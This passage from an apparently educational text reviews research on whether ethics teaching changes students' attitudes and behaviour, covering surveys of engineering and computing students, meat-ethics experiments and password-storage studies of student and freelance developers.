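The Toronto surveys covered a few terms, long enough for researchers to see EASE scores fall between one term and the next. To study longer periods, researchers can run a cross-sectional study, which surveys different people at the same time, such as first-year and final-year students, or graduates who took an ethics course and graduates who didn't. They can also run a longitudinal study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, sometimes for years.

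Cross-sectional comparisons are quick, but the groups may have differed before the teaching began. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from research by Canney and Bielefeldt at five US institutions. Environmental engineering students had more positive attitudes to social responsibility than civil engineering students, who had more positive attitudes than mechanical engineering students. The gaps were widest among first-year students, who had taken few courses in their major, so students with different attitudes had probably chosen different majors.

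Comparing year groups can also mislead because each group grew up at a different time. A student finishing a four-year degree in spring 2026 started before the release of ChatGPT, while a first-year student may have used chatbots for much of high school. If their views on AI risk differ, the degree may not be the cause.

Longitudinal studies avoid these problems by comparing each student's answers with their earlier ones. However, students get older, take jobs and follow the news during those years, so a change in their answers may not come from the teaching. Many students also stop replying.

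### Ethics courses and confidence

In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, a cross-sectional study, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues compared people who had taken a computing ethics course with people who hadn't. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit people in the US with an education in computer science. Two rounds of the survey, about three weeks apart, produced 474 and 464 usable responses. The respondents' average age was 29, and just over half were undergraduates.

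The researchers used the first round to find groups of questions, called factors, that people tended to answer in similar ways. They used the second round to check the groupings and to ask whether people had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism, which about 62% had. The table shows how strongly taking a course was associated with each factor.

| Factor | What a high score means | β | Approximate gap, in points |
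| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal effectiveness | Confidence in discussing ethical issues and acting ethically | .30 | 0.7 |
| System responsiveness | Belief that workplaces and colleagues respond to ethical concerns | .27 | 0.6 |
| Techno-solutionism | Belief that technology alone can solve all problems | .17 | 0.4 |
| Valuing ethics training | Belief that software engineers should study ethics and social impacts | .11 | 0.2 |
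| Valuing marginalised perspectives | Belief that software design needs input from marginalised groups | .08 | 0.2 |
| Valuing technical training | Belief that software engineers should study subjects such as databases | −.01 | 0 |

β (beta) is a standardised regression coefficient. It measures how closely two things are associated after adjusting for other differences between people, here student status, ethnicity, gender and age. A β of .30 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first measure score, on average, 0.30 standard deviations higher on the second. Zero means no association.

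That definition is awkward when the first measure is a yes-or-no answer. When 62% of people answer yes, the step from no to yes is about two standard deviations, so a β of .30 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between people who had taken a course and people who hadn't. The last column of the table converts each β this way into points on the survey's 1-to-6 scale.

The top three associations are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the last two are not statistically significant. Padiyath and colleagues took the results as a sign that ethics education is developing the traits needed for ethical behaviour, but acknowledged that their survey relied on self-reports and that unmeasured factors could have affected the results. Confidence before the course is one such factor. People who had studied ethics only in modules would probably have answered no, which could make courses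 look less effective than they are.

Many of the respondents had probably taken their course years earlier, so if the courses did cause the differences, some of the effect may have lasted. But the survey recorded only whether people had taken a course, not when.

The techno-solutionism result is the most surprising, because ethics teachers usually want students to see the limits of technology. People who had taken a course agreed more, on average, with statements such as "Datasets that are large enough can overcome any bias in collection". This belief is dangerous for someone who builds AI systems, since a model trained on a larger set of biased hiring records would only learn the same bias more precisely.

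Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may be presenting ethical problems as technical puzzles. A fairness lesson that ends with a formula for correcting a model could well have this effect. Optimism is another possible explanation. People who scored high on techno-solutionism also tended to believe that workplaces respond to concerns (a correlation of .44), so both scores may partly reflect general optimism.

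A third possibility, that some people tend to agree with any survey statement, is less convincing because techno-solutionism had almost no correlation with valuing ethics training or marginalised perspectives. People who agreed with everything would have scored high on all three.

### Acting on a concern at work

Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience, including internships, whether they had encountered an ethical concern at work. If they had, the researchers asked whether they had acted on it, such as by raising it with a colleague, refusing to work on a project or telling someone outside the organisation. Among the 132 people in the analysis of action, those who had acted scored higher on personal effectiveness (β = .16) and system responsiveness (β = .21).

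The statistical evidence for these two links is weaker than the paper implies when it describes both as strong. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05, meaning that chance alone would produce an association at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Running two tests makes a false positive more likely, so Padiyath and colleagues lowered their threshold to .025. Their table marks both links with one star, which indicates a p-value between .01 and .05, so either could be above .025.

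People who had noticed a concern placed slightly more value on ethics training and marginalised perspectives (β = .13 and .12). The same problem applies here, because both results again have one star and the corrected threshold for that set of tests was .017.

Even if the links are real, action may have come before confidence. Someone who raised a concern and saw a manager fix it would have good reason to agree in a later survey that employers listen to concerns. Padiyath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first.

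More importantly for teaching, they did not test whether people who had taken an ethics course were more likely to have acted. They tested whether courses were associated with attitudes and whether attitudes were associated with action. Together, these results do not show that courses lead to action, because both associations are so weak that they are compatible with almost any association between courses and action. People who had taken a course could have acted more often than the others, less often or equally often. A direct test would compare how often each group acted when faced with a similar concern.

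### Cech's study of engineering students

Sociologist Erin Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) examines whether an engineering degree makes students care more or less about the public. Cech followed students at four US colleges, which NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014) describes as a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college. Students answered a survey once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation, according to EdTech Magazine (2013).

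Cech tracked four measures of concern for public welfare. For one, a "social consciousness" scale, students rated the importance of helping others in need, promoting racial understanding, being active in their community and improving society. Students also rated the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities and of understanding the consequences of technology.

The average social consciousness score of 326 engineering students fell from 2.94 in their first year to 2.74 in their fourth, on what appears to be a four-point scale. The standard errors that Howland and colleagues reproduce imply a fall of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is worrying across a profession even though it is small for one person. The students' ratings of ethical responsibilities and the consequences of technology also declined. According to *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*,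 UNC Charlotte's summary of the study, concern did not recover after college among those who took engineering jobs.

The fall is striking because engineering students learn their profession's code of ethics, which tells them to protect public safety, health and welfare. Cech attributes it to a "culture of disengagement" in the rest of the degree. In slides based on the paper, Cech divides this culture into three parts:

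- depoliticisation, or treating engineering as separate from social and political questions
- technical/social dualism, which separates "technical" from "social" work and gives the social side less value
- meritocratic ideology, the belief that people succeed through talent, training and motivation, and fail because they lack them.

Nadia's colleagues at the hospital software company could have absorbed all three. They might treat ranking patients as a purely technical problem, leave its effect on older people to the hospital, and assume that anyone who gets worse care has made worse choices. An ethics module would then have to counteract hundreds of hours of teaching in which nobody mentions patients.

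Some evidence supports this explanation. Students saw ethical and social issues, policy, general education and writing as less central to their programmes than mathematics, science and technical advances. Cech also linked students' concern for public welfare to what they thought their programme emphasised, and called this a "silver lining" because programmes can change their emphasis. But the link relies on students' own impressions, and a student who cares about ethics may notice it more in lectures and so report more emphasis on it.

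According to UNC Charlotte, there was little variation between the four colleges, despite their different histories and missions. This similarity also has more than one possible explanation. Engineering may have the same culture everywhere, or students of any subject may become less idealistic as they get closer to needing a job. Researchers would have to follow students in other subjects over the same years to separate these explanations.

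Howland and colleagues cite two earlier studies that provide a partial comparison. In a 1993 study by Astin, engineering graduates were more pessimistic than other graduates about their ability to change society. In a 2000 study by Sax and colleagues, engineering students were less committed to social action. These differences fit Cech's theory, but they could already have existed when the students chose engineering.

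Students may also have changed how they interpreted the questions. A first-year student might call "professional and ethical responsibilities" very important without knowing what they involve. After an internship, the same student might give a lower but better-informed rating. In that case, concern would have fallen less than the scores did.

### A later study that found no decline

Howland and colleagues tried to reproduce part of Cech's result. They surveyed engineering and technology students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in their first, fifth and eighth semesters, from fall 2015 to spring 2019. Four of their questions closely matched Cech's social consciousness scale.

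| Study | First year | Final year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cech (326 students) | 2.94 | 2.74 | −0.20 |
| Howland and colleagues (278 students) | 2.97 | 2.95 | −0.02 |

Students in the two studies started out about equally concerned, but only those in Cech's study became less so. The questions were worded slightly differently; Cech asked about "being active in my community", for instance, while Howland and colleagues asked about volunteering in it. That difference seems too small to explain the different results.

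The years in which students were at college may matter more. *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (November 2013) reported Cech's findings from surveys spanning about five and a half years, so her students must have started college by about 2008. The later group lived through the 2016 US election and an intense national debate about race. Howland and colleagues suggest that this may explain why promoting racial understanding became more important to their students. That was one of the four questions on the scale, so the increase could have hidden a decline in the other three. None of those changed significantly, though, so any hidden decline was probably small.

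The longer survey had some encouraging results. By their final year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more disagreed that risky uses of new technologies, such as social networking sites, are entirely the users' responsibility. The second question is especially relevant to AI because a developer who holds users responsible for every harm has little reason to test a model before release.

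Students also rated seven considerations in engineering work. Health and safety came first in all three surveys, and ethics came third, behind technical considerations. Environmental considerations rose from sixth to fourth. Social considerations came last every time, although Howland and colleagues suspect students found the term too vague.

Students' average score on eight multiple-choice questions about ethics and what to do in difficult situations rose from 5.57 to 5.91 over four years. Howland and colleagues concluded that ethics education is having a positive effect, but the evidence is thin. The gain is about a third of one question, and students might have improved just as much through internships, growing older or seeing the same questions three times.

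Another difficulty is dropout, as only 226 (30%) of the 757 students who answered the first survey answered all three. Those who later dropped out of the study had similar average scores on the first survey to those who stayed. This is reassuring, but it cannot show whether both groups changed in the same way afterwards.

At Brigham Young, only 33 of 209 students completed all three surveys. Many students there interrupt their degrees for a volunteer church mission of 18 or 24 months, and those who did were ineligible for the later surveys, so the study may have lost some of its most service-minded participants. The final results also exclude students who left engineering and technology majors, including any who left because they saw little concern for society in the field.

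The long gaps between surveys limit what the study can show about particular lessons. The first two surveys were two years apart, so if a module raised students' concern for a term and the effect then faded, as happened to EASE scores at Toronto, the surveys would miss the change.

Members of the same team have since extended their research to working engineers. *Exploring Perceptions of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Engineering Students and Professionals* discusses how hard it is to study ethics in organisations, and quotes a description of ethics as "abstract, riddled with biases, constantly evolving". Researchers can ask all students about the same situations, but at work one engineer may face a serious dilemma in the first month while another may go years without one.

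### Better reasoning, more cheating

The much larger Student Engineering Ethical Development (SEED) study, led by Cynthia Finelli, Donald Carpenter and Trevor Harding, covered 3,914 engineering undergraduates at 18 US institutions. The students answered 152 questions about their knowledge of ethics, their behaviour and their experience of ethics teaching, and took a newer version of the Defining Issues Test, the test of moral reasoning that Drake and colleagues used at Georgia Tech. Two years later, 450 of them took the survey again.

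According to Howland and colleagues' summary, students' moral reasoning improved over the two years, but their knowledge of engineering ethics did not meaningfully improve. They had answered only about three of five knowledge questions correctly in the original survey, so they had plenty of room to improve. Students did more volunteering and community projects, but they also became more likely to cheat.

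This combination makes more sense if ethical development has separate parts, as in Rest's four components, than if it is a single quality that goes up or down. A student can get better at judging a dilemma on paper without becoming more motivated to do the right thing when a deadline is close. Cheating may also help predict later conduct, because several studies have linked dishonesty at college with dishonesty at work. But older students have harder courses and more opportunities to cheat, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that their values got worse.

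Only 450 of the original 3,914 students (11%) returned. People who agree to repeat a long survey about ethics are probably more conscientious than average, so cheating may have risen more in the full sample than the study found.

The improvement in moral reasoning could also have come from two more years of college rather than from ethics teaching. Howland and colleagues mention a cross-sectional study by Wu and colleagues that gave the same test to engineering students at one US university and found no significant difference between first-year students and seniors. That conflicts with the SEED result, but a study at a single university has fewer students, and other differences between the year groups could have hidden an improvement.

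### Three years of AI ethics in Nigeria

Cech, Howland and the SEED researchers all studied engineers, and none of them focused on AI. *Three-Year Study Reveals AI Ethics Skills Grow Unevenly in Students* (2026) describes a study that followed computer science students in Nigeria for three years and measured their awareness of AI ethics, their reflection on it and how responsibly they thought they used AI. All three "grew substantially", but independently of one another, with no coordinated progression from knowledge to action.

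For example, if every student in a class becomes more aware of AI ethics and reports using AI more responsibly, both averages rise. But the students whose awareness rose most may be no more likely than the others to have greatly improved how they use AI. A teacher who looked only at the averages might conclude that awareness had led to better behaviour, when something else could have caused each change.

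Students may have become more aware of bias through their lectures, and more careful with chatbots because the university started punishing undisclosed use. Over three years, they could also have learned about AI's failures from the news or from using it every day. Only a control group could separate the effects of these influences from those of the teaching.

Measurement error can also make linked changes look independent. A student's questionnaire score varies from day to day, and subtracting one score from another combines the errors in both. Suppose the true correlation between growth in awareness and growth in responsible use is .50, but only 40% of the variation in each measured change is real and the rest is random error. The expected correlation in the data is then .50 × √(.40 × .40) = .20, which researchers studying a small class could easily mistake for no relationship.

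Another weakness of the responsible-use measure is that students rated themselves. As they learn more about AI ethics, they may notice faults in their own conduct that they used to overlook. A student who starts checking a chatbot's code for security flaws might give themselves a lower rating than before because they now see how many they had missed. Such ratings would weaken the apparent link between knowledge and action, even if the teaching had made students more careful.

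Researchers could check this by collecting some of the students' work each year, such as code they wrote with AI and a record of how they tested it. If awareness and responsible use still developed separately, departments would have a good reason to teach and assess them separately. For example, a student who passed a test on the risks of AI-generated code might still have to show, in a programming assignment, that they had checked for those risks.

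## Controlled experiments on ethics teaching

Students who take an ethics course may differ from those who don't in ways that no survey records. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the teaching. Suppose a department randomly assigns half of 200 students to a module on unsafe deployment and the other half to one on accessible design. The two groups will have roughly equal numbers of conscientious students and of students who already worry about AI, even if nobody has measured either trait. Chance will still leave some imbalance, but researchers can calculate how large a difference it is likely to produce. If the groups' later behavior differs by more than that, the modules are the likely cause.

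Researchers often have to assign whole classes rather than individual students, because a teacher can't give half a room a different lecture. This weakens the comparison. A study that randomly picks one of two 100-student classes to take an ethics module has 200 participants but makes only one random choice. It can't distinguish the effect of the module from the effect of an unusually good teacher in one class. Random assignment also doesn't fix a poor outcome measure or correct for students who drop out afterwards.

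### Reading a code of ethics before eleven decisions

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a very simple form of ethics teaching, which is to show people the rules. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and paid a survey company to find 105 US software developers with at least five years' experience.

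All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM Code of Ethics, and they were given a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma, by choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure.

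Seven of the vignettes came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students. McNamara and colleagues favoured dilemmas that had divided nine graduate students in a pilot, since a code of ethics can't improve a decision that everyone already gets right. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an official test.

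The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The published counts imply these results for the emissions case:

| Would write the test-evading software | Saw the code | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

Students who saw the code of ethics were slightly less willing to write the software, and professionals who saw it were slightly more willing. If the code had no effect, chance would tend to produce small differences in opposite directions like these.

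The study could easily have missed a modest effect, though. When answers to a vignette split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between groups is roughly 25 percentage points for students and 19 for professionals. On the user-data vignette, 28% of students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of the control group, and even that gap was not significant.

The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder, and both might have made people more careful. More importantly for universities, reading a code for a few minutes differs from taking a course, because participants had no discussion, no practice in applying the code and no feedback. They also reported what they would do, which McNamara and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what they would do at work.

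One result was more encouraging. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teachers could help developers connect their own decisions to notorious cases. That is worth trying, but the students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal. Those who follow the news may also care more about pollution or fraud, and a student who recognises the story already knows what happened to the company. A simple trial could test whether knowing the story makes the difference by giving it to a random half of the students, then presenting everyone with a dilemma that resembles it less obviously.

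### Meat purchases after a philosophy class

Few experiments observe what students do after an ethics class. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) identified only two studies of honesty in laboratory settings and two economics studies with usable data on donations to student charities. The four studies suggested no overall effect but were too few to support a conclusion.

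Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a much larger experiment on teaching the ethics of eating meat, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They chose this topic partly because campus receipts record what students buy. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after studying the arguments against eating it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but reported eating it about as often.

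The experiment began with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. About half the discussion groups read a ten-page article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, and debated it for 50 minutes. They also got a link to an optional 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other groups had a similar lesson on whether people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. The researchers later obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

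| Share of purchases containing meat | Before the class | After the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meat ethics, purchases of $4.99 or more | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Charity ethics, purchases of $4.99 or more | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Meat ethics, all purchases | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Charity ethics, all purchases | 27.9% | 28.7% |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share with meat fell by about six percentage points in the meat ethics group and hardly changed in the other. Many students seem to have cut back a little. The researchers could identify only two clear vegetarians after the class, and one of them had bought no meat before it either. The effect lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading.

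Students' opinions changed too. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But opinions only weakly predicted purchases. The correlation between agreeing with the statement and buying meat was −.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Even a stated plan to choose other food accounted for only about 5%. Teaching can therefore change both attitudes and behaviour without the attitudes showing which students behave differently, so the module surveys at Harvard and Toronto, which measured attitudes and confidence, may be a poor guide to behaviour.

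The experiment was not fully randomised. In spring, students signed up for paired discussion groups at the same hour without knowing which topic each would cover, which is close to random. The researchers couldn't repeat this in the fall. Teaching assistants also chose their topic, and all those who taught meat ethics were vegetarians, so students may have been influenced by a likeable vegetarian as much as by the argument. The statistical models accounted for repeated purchases by the same student, but not for students being grouped under a shared teacher. The result is therefore probably less certain than the published p-values suggest.

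The same study found no effect on a second measure. Students received a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, but only a third of them used it. Of those who did, about 10% in each group bought a vegetarian or vegan item. These purchases were too few to rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in the receipts.

The charity lesson may even have backfired. Students who read that they should give up luxuries were less likely than the meat ethics group to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on them (d = 0.25). They may have resented the argument or realised how much they would have to give up. A lesson that tells future developers to refuse lucrative work could provoke the same reaction.

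*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports the same team's repeat of the lesson, this time with teaching assistants who had a range of diets. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases among 113 students who had the lesson, and stayed constant among 226 students from outside the three courses. The comparison group was not randomised and the sample of 113 was small, but the repeated effect is reassuring. Opinions also shifted among students whose assistants had said they ate meat, which makes it less likely that the first result depended entirely on vegetarian teachers.

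### Three years of meals after one talk

The pandemic stopped Schwitzgebel and colleagues from testing for effects lasting a year or more. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) were able to track effects for three years in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*. They randomly assigned economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles to hear either a 50-minute talk about meat or a lesson on economic inequality.

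The speaker spent about 25 minutes on meat's contribution to climate change and 20 on the health benefits of eating less of it. Students played a game in which they picked the food with the lower carbon footprint, and received a list of plant-based meals available in the college dining halls. At the end, the speaker encouraged them to eat less meat. The researchers then tracked more than 103,000 meals bought by 213 students, an average of 485 each.

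The study estimated the effect using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group that heard the talk. Before the talk, meat made up 59% of meals in the talk group and 66% in the control group, so comparing the groups only afterwards would have counted this existing gap as part of the talk's effect.

| Change in the share of meals with meat, relative to the control group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
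| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All participants (213 at the start) | −4.6 points | −6.4 points | −9.7 points |
| Students who bought meals in all three years (145) | −7.5 points | −7.9 points | −9.7 points |

The second row suggests that the average effect in the first row grew each year mostly because students who had responded less to the talk left early, mainly by graduating. Among those who stayed, the effect was fairly steady. Over the whole period and all participants, it was 5.6 points.

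Three years is a remarkably long time for the effect of one class to last, but only ten classes took part, so one or two unusual ones could have influenced the result. The lasting effect is also hard to reconcile with an earlier paper on the same experiment. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe that paper, meat purchases in the talk group dropped from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly their old level by the end of the first year, while the control group's purchases stayed about constant. I give more weight to the later analysis, because it covers three times as many years and adjusts for differences between individual students and dates, but another college should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the three-year figure.

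Other attempts to change people's diets have failed. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments with a 20-minute documentary. The film changed viewers' intentions, sometimes greatly, but not what they ate. The Occidental talk was longer, came with a list of specific meals and took place at the college where the students ate. Any of these differences might explain why it did better, but no experiment has compared them directly.

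### How a meal differs from challenging an employer

The food experiments show that a short lesson can change real behaviour for weeks and perhaps years, but choosing lunch is an unusually favourable test. A student who wants to eat less meat can find a labelled alternative on the same menu at a similar price, needs nobody's permission to choose it, and can try again the next day after a lapse. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because such choices are obvious and frequent. They contrasted it with a resolution like "be kinder", which gives no clear moment to act.

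Nadia, the graduate working on the hospital program, has none of these advantages. Nobody tells her that releasing the program untested is an ethical choice, so she has to notice this herself. The problem may come up once in several years, long after her module. Speaking up would be public, could annoy her manager and might delay a sale. Even if she does everything right, somebody else makes the decision, whereas a student who wants lentils can simply order them.

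Food choices are also much easier to study because people make them so often. With hundreds of meals per student, researchers can detect a small change in habits. If each person made only one decision, a study would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 52% to 45%. If only one graduate in five faced a comparable problem at work, the study would have to follow about 4,000 graduates per group. This is one reason to expect little experimental evidence about whistleblowing, whether or not ethics courses encourage it. Phishing training is easier to test because an employer can send its staff fake emails repeatedly.

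Some of the decisions that AI risk teaching is meant to influence are routine, like choosing what to eat for lunch. Developers decide many times a week whether to check code written by an AI tool, or whether to paste a customer's records into a chatbot. They can usually make the safer choice alone, with little effort or personal risk. The food experiments give more reason for optimism about habits like these than about confrontations such as refusing to ship a product.

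### Averages across many studies

*A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) averaged the effect sizes from evaluations of 25 programmes and found that the programmes had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. Moreira, Teixeira and Leão reached a more positive conclusion in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, but they also found that teaching methods varied greatly and that there were weaknesses in how researchers measured the results. They called for more control groups, follow-up measurements and studies of behaviour.

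In 2009, Antes and colleagues published a meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences, and Watts and colleagues published another in 2017. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that the 2017 review did not attempt to use behaviour as a measure of success. Almost all the studies available to it had tested moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of professional standards. Averaging their results gives a more precise estimate of learning, the second of Kirkpatrick's levels, but provides no evidence about conduct.

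Teachers might look to these reviews when choosing a format, such as case discussions instead of lectures. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity* covers 21 studies of nursing students in Asia and the Middle East, and sorts programmes into lecture-style teaching and participatory teaching built around situations. One of the 21, by Yeom and colleagues, evaluated a seven-week programme of lectures, discussions and films. Students' total moral sensitivity score did not change, and the study had no control group to show what would have happened without the programme.

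Comparing teaching formats across studies brings back the selection problem, even if every study is a perfect randomised trial. If ten trials of case discussions had an average effect of d = 0.5 and ten trials of lectures averaged 0.2, the gap might not be due to the format. Students were randomised within each trial, but universities weren't randomly assigned to use cases. Those that did may have had smaller classes, more teaching hours and keener teachers. They may also have used a test made up of cases, which would give their students an advantage. Analysts can adjust for differences that the original papers report, such as course length, but 20 trials are enough to adjust for only a few, and many papers don't report how good the teacher was.

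Comparing both formats in the same study works better, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues did in their follow-up on meat. Half the discussion groups saw the factory-farm film before their debate, and 13 of the 15 instructors taught both kinds of group. The researchers expected the film to strengthen the effect on purchases. Afterwards, 51% of students in the film groups and 56% in the others agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The film may have had more influence on what students bought, but the purchase data were too limited to be sure. A review comparing separate studies with and without films could easily have missed how little the film affected students' opinions.

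### Rehearsing what to say

None of these lessons gave students practice in challenging someone. Giving Voice to Values, a programme that Mary Gentile developed for business schools, is built around such practice. Students are given a character who has already decided what is right, and they work out whom the character should approach to get it done, what objections to expect and how to answer them. They then write a script, say it aloud and get comments from classmates.

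Nadia might prepare for her manager to reply that the hospital has already approved the program. She could answer that the approval was based on tests with younger patients, and offer to run a two-week trial on the hospital's own records. The manager would find that offer easier to accept than an accusation. The scripts that Pappas and Berne proposed for engineers work in much the same way, and target the last of Rest's components, the step from intention to action.

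The food experiments offer some indirect support for rehearsal. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that a lesson might change behaviour without changing beliefs if it leads students who already disapprove of factory farming to make a specific plan, such as ordering the vegetarian dish at lunch tomorrow. A script for speaking up is also a specific plan, so rehearsing one might work in the same way. But evidence that students feel readier to speak would not show that they will speak, because Mathur and colleagues found large changes in intention without a change in behaviour.

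People can also practice ethics in the setting where they will need it. *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics* describes a 2017 study by Khaje Mozaffari and colleagues, in which medical trainees took a 12-hour workshop. For three months, ethics professors also joined the morning meetings where trainees presented their patients. After the training, presentations met standards such as protecting the patient's privacy in more than 75% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how much the training contributed, and trainees may behave better with an ethics professor in the room. Still, the study measured what trainees did at work, which few ethics courses do.

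A randomised trial of rehearsal for computing students would be fairly simple to run. Half the lab groups in a course could write and practise an objection to an untested release, while the other half discussed the same case for the same length of time. Some weeks later, each student would attend a staged planning meeting about a different product, where an actor playing the manager would propose skipping a safety test. Markers who didn't know which lesson a student had taken would record whether the student objected and what they proposed instead.

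Students would have to face the actor one at a time, because in a group meeting one confident student could influence the others and make the whole group look well trained. At the end of the second meat ethics lesson, Schwitzgebel and colleagues invited each class to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and said they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

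## Experiments in which students and developers write secure code

Examining a program is easier than staging a meeting with an actor for every student. The program records what the student did, so researchers can check whether it includes a known protection, and a second person can repeat the check months later. If the instructions never mention the risk, researchers can also see whether the student dealt with it unprompted. The program does not show why a protection is missing, so some researchers also interview the people who wrote the code.

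### Storing a password

If a website stores passwords in plain text, meaning exactly as users typed them, anyone who steals the database can log in as any user and try the same passwords on other websites.

A hash function reduces the danger by turning a password into a fixed-length string, called a hash, that is impractical to reverse. The site stores only the hash. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief can still hash a million common passwords and look for matches. Those million calculations test every account at once, because people with the same password have the same hash.

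A salt is a random value that the site creates for each user, combines with the password before hashing, and stores beside the result. The thief now has to hash the list separately for each user, so attacking a site with 1,000 users takes a billion calculations instead of a million. Functions such as bcrypt and PBKDF2 also repeat the calculation many times. With 10,000 repetitions, the billion becomes 10 trillion. Older functions such as MD5 run so fast that using them once barely slows a thief down.

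### Students who had to think of security themselves

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to add user registration to a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code for building applications. Half of each group used Spring, which has built-in functions for password storage, and half used JSF and had to write or find their own. Everyone could search the web.

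All ten students who had not been asked for security stored the passwords in plain text. Seven of the ten who had been asked at least hashed them. The researchers also scored each program out of seven for details such as the salt and the number of repetitions. Four students scored six, which the researchers counted as industry best practice.

The team then expanded the experiment to 40 students, including 18 of the original 20, and reported the results in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018). None of the 20 unprompted students hashed the passwords in their final program, compared with 12 of the 20 prompted ones. Two unprompted students tried to, compared with 14 prompted students.

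Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, comparing the groups helps to distinguish students' ability to protect a password from their tendency to do it unprompted. The results suggest that about 60% of these students could protect a password, at least minimally, when asked, but almost none would do it otherwise. The other 40% didn't manage it even when asked, some because they were struggling to get the rest of the program to work.

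The interviews in the first study support this reading. All five unprompted Spring students understood hashing well, but none had used it. A prompted student who could explain neither hashing nor salting called Spring's built-in function and scored six out of seven. A written exam on hashing would have ranked these students in the wrong order. In a pilot, some unprompted participants finished the task and then went back to add the protection after reading survey questions about password security, so they evidently had the skill and needed only a reminder.

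Lack of knowledge still mattered. In the larger study, eight of the 20 unprompted students said they hadn't known that hashing and salting were important for storing passwords. Three said they had put functionality first, three knew that security was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out, and two said it wasn't part of the task. Two others wrongly believed their programs were secure, and the remaining two had tried to make theirs secure but failed. Naiakshina and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may be unreliable, because students might claim knowledge or ignorance to avoid embarrassment.

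Students in the 2018 study also reported which security classes they had taken. The study found no significant link between classes and secure code, but it was far too small to show that classes don't help. The estimated odds of writing a secure program were 39% higher for students who had taken such classes, with a 95% confidence interval from a 71% reduction to a sevenfold increase. The unprompted students, who were half the sample, added almost nothing to this comparison because none of them wrote a secure program.

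### Freelancers and company developers

Of the 28 students whose programs were insecure, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers online. The freelancers built the registration system for a sports photo site and learned only afterwards that it was research. The researchers excluded one freelancer from the main comparison because he had suspected it was a study.

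| Used at least a hash function | Not asked for secure storage | Asked for secure storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers, first version | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |

Asking for security made a large difference among both students and freelancers. Without a prompt, freelancers did slightly better than students, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Some freelancers stored passwords insecurely even though they believed the job was real. Of 30 freelancers who said they stored passwords securely even without instructions, 14 had first sent an insecure version.

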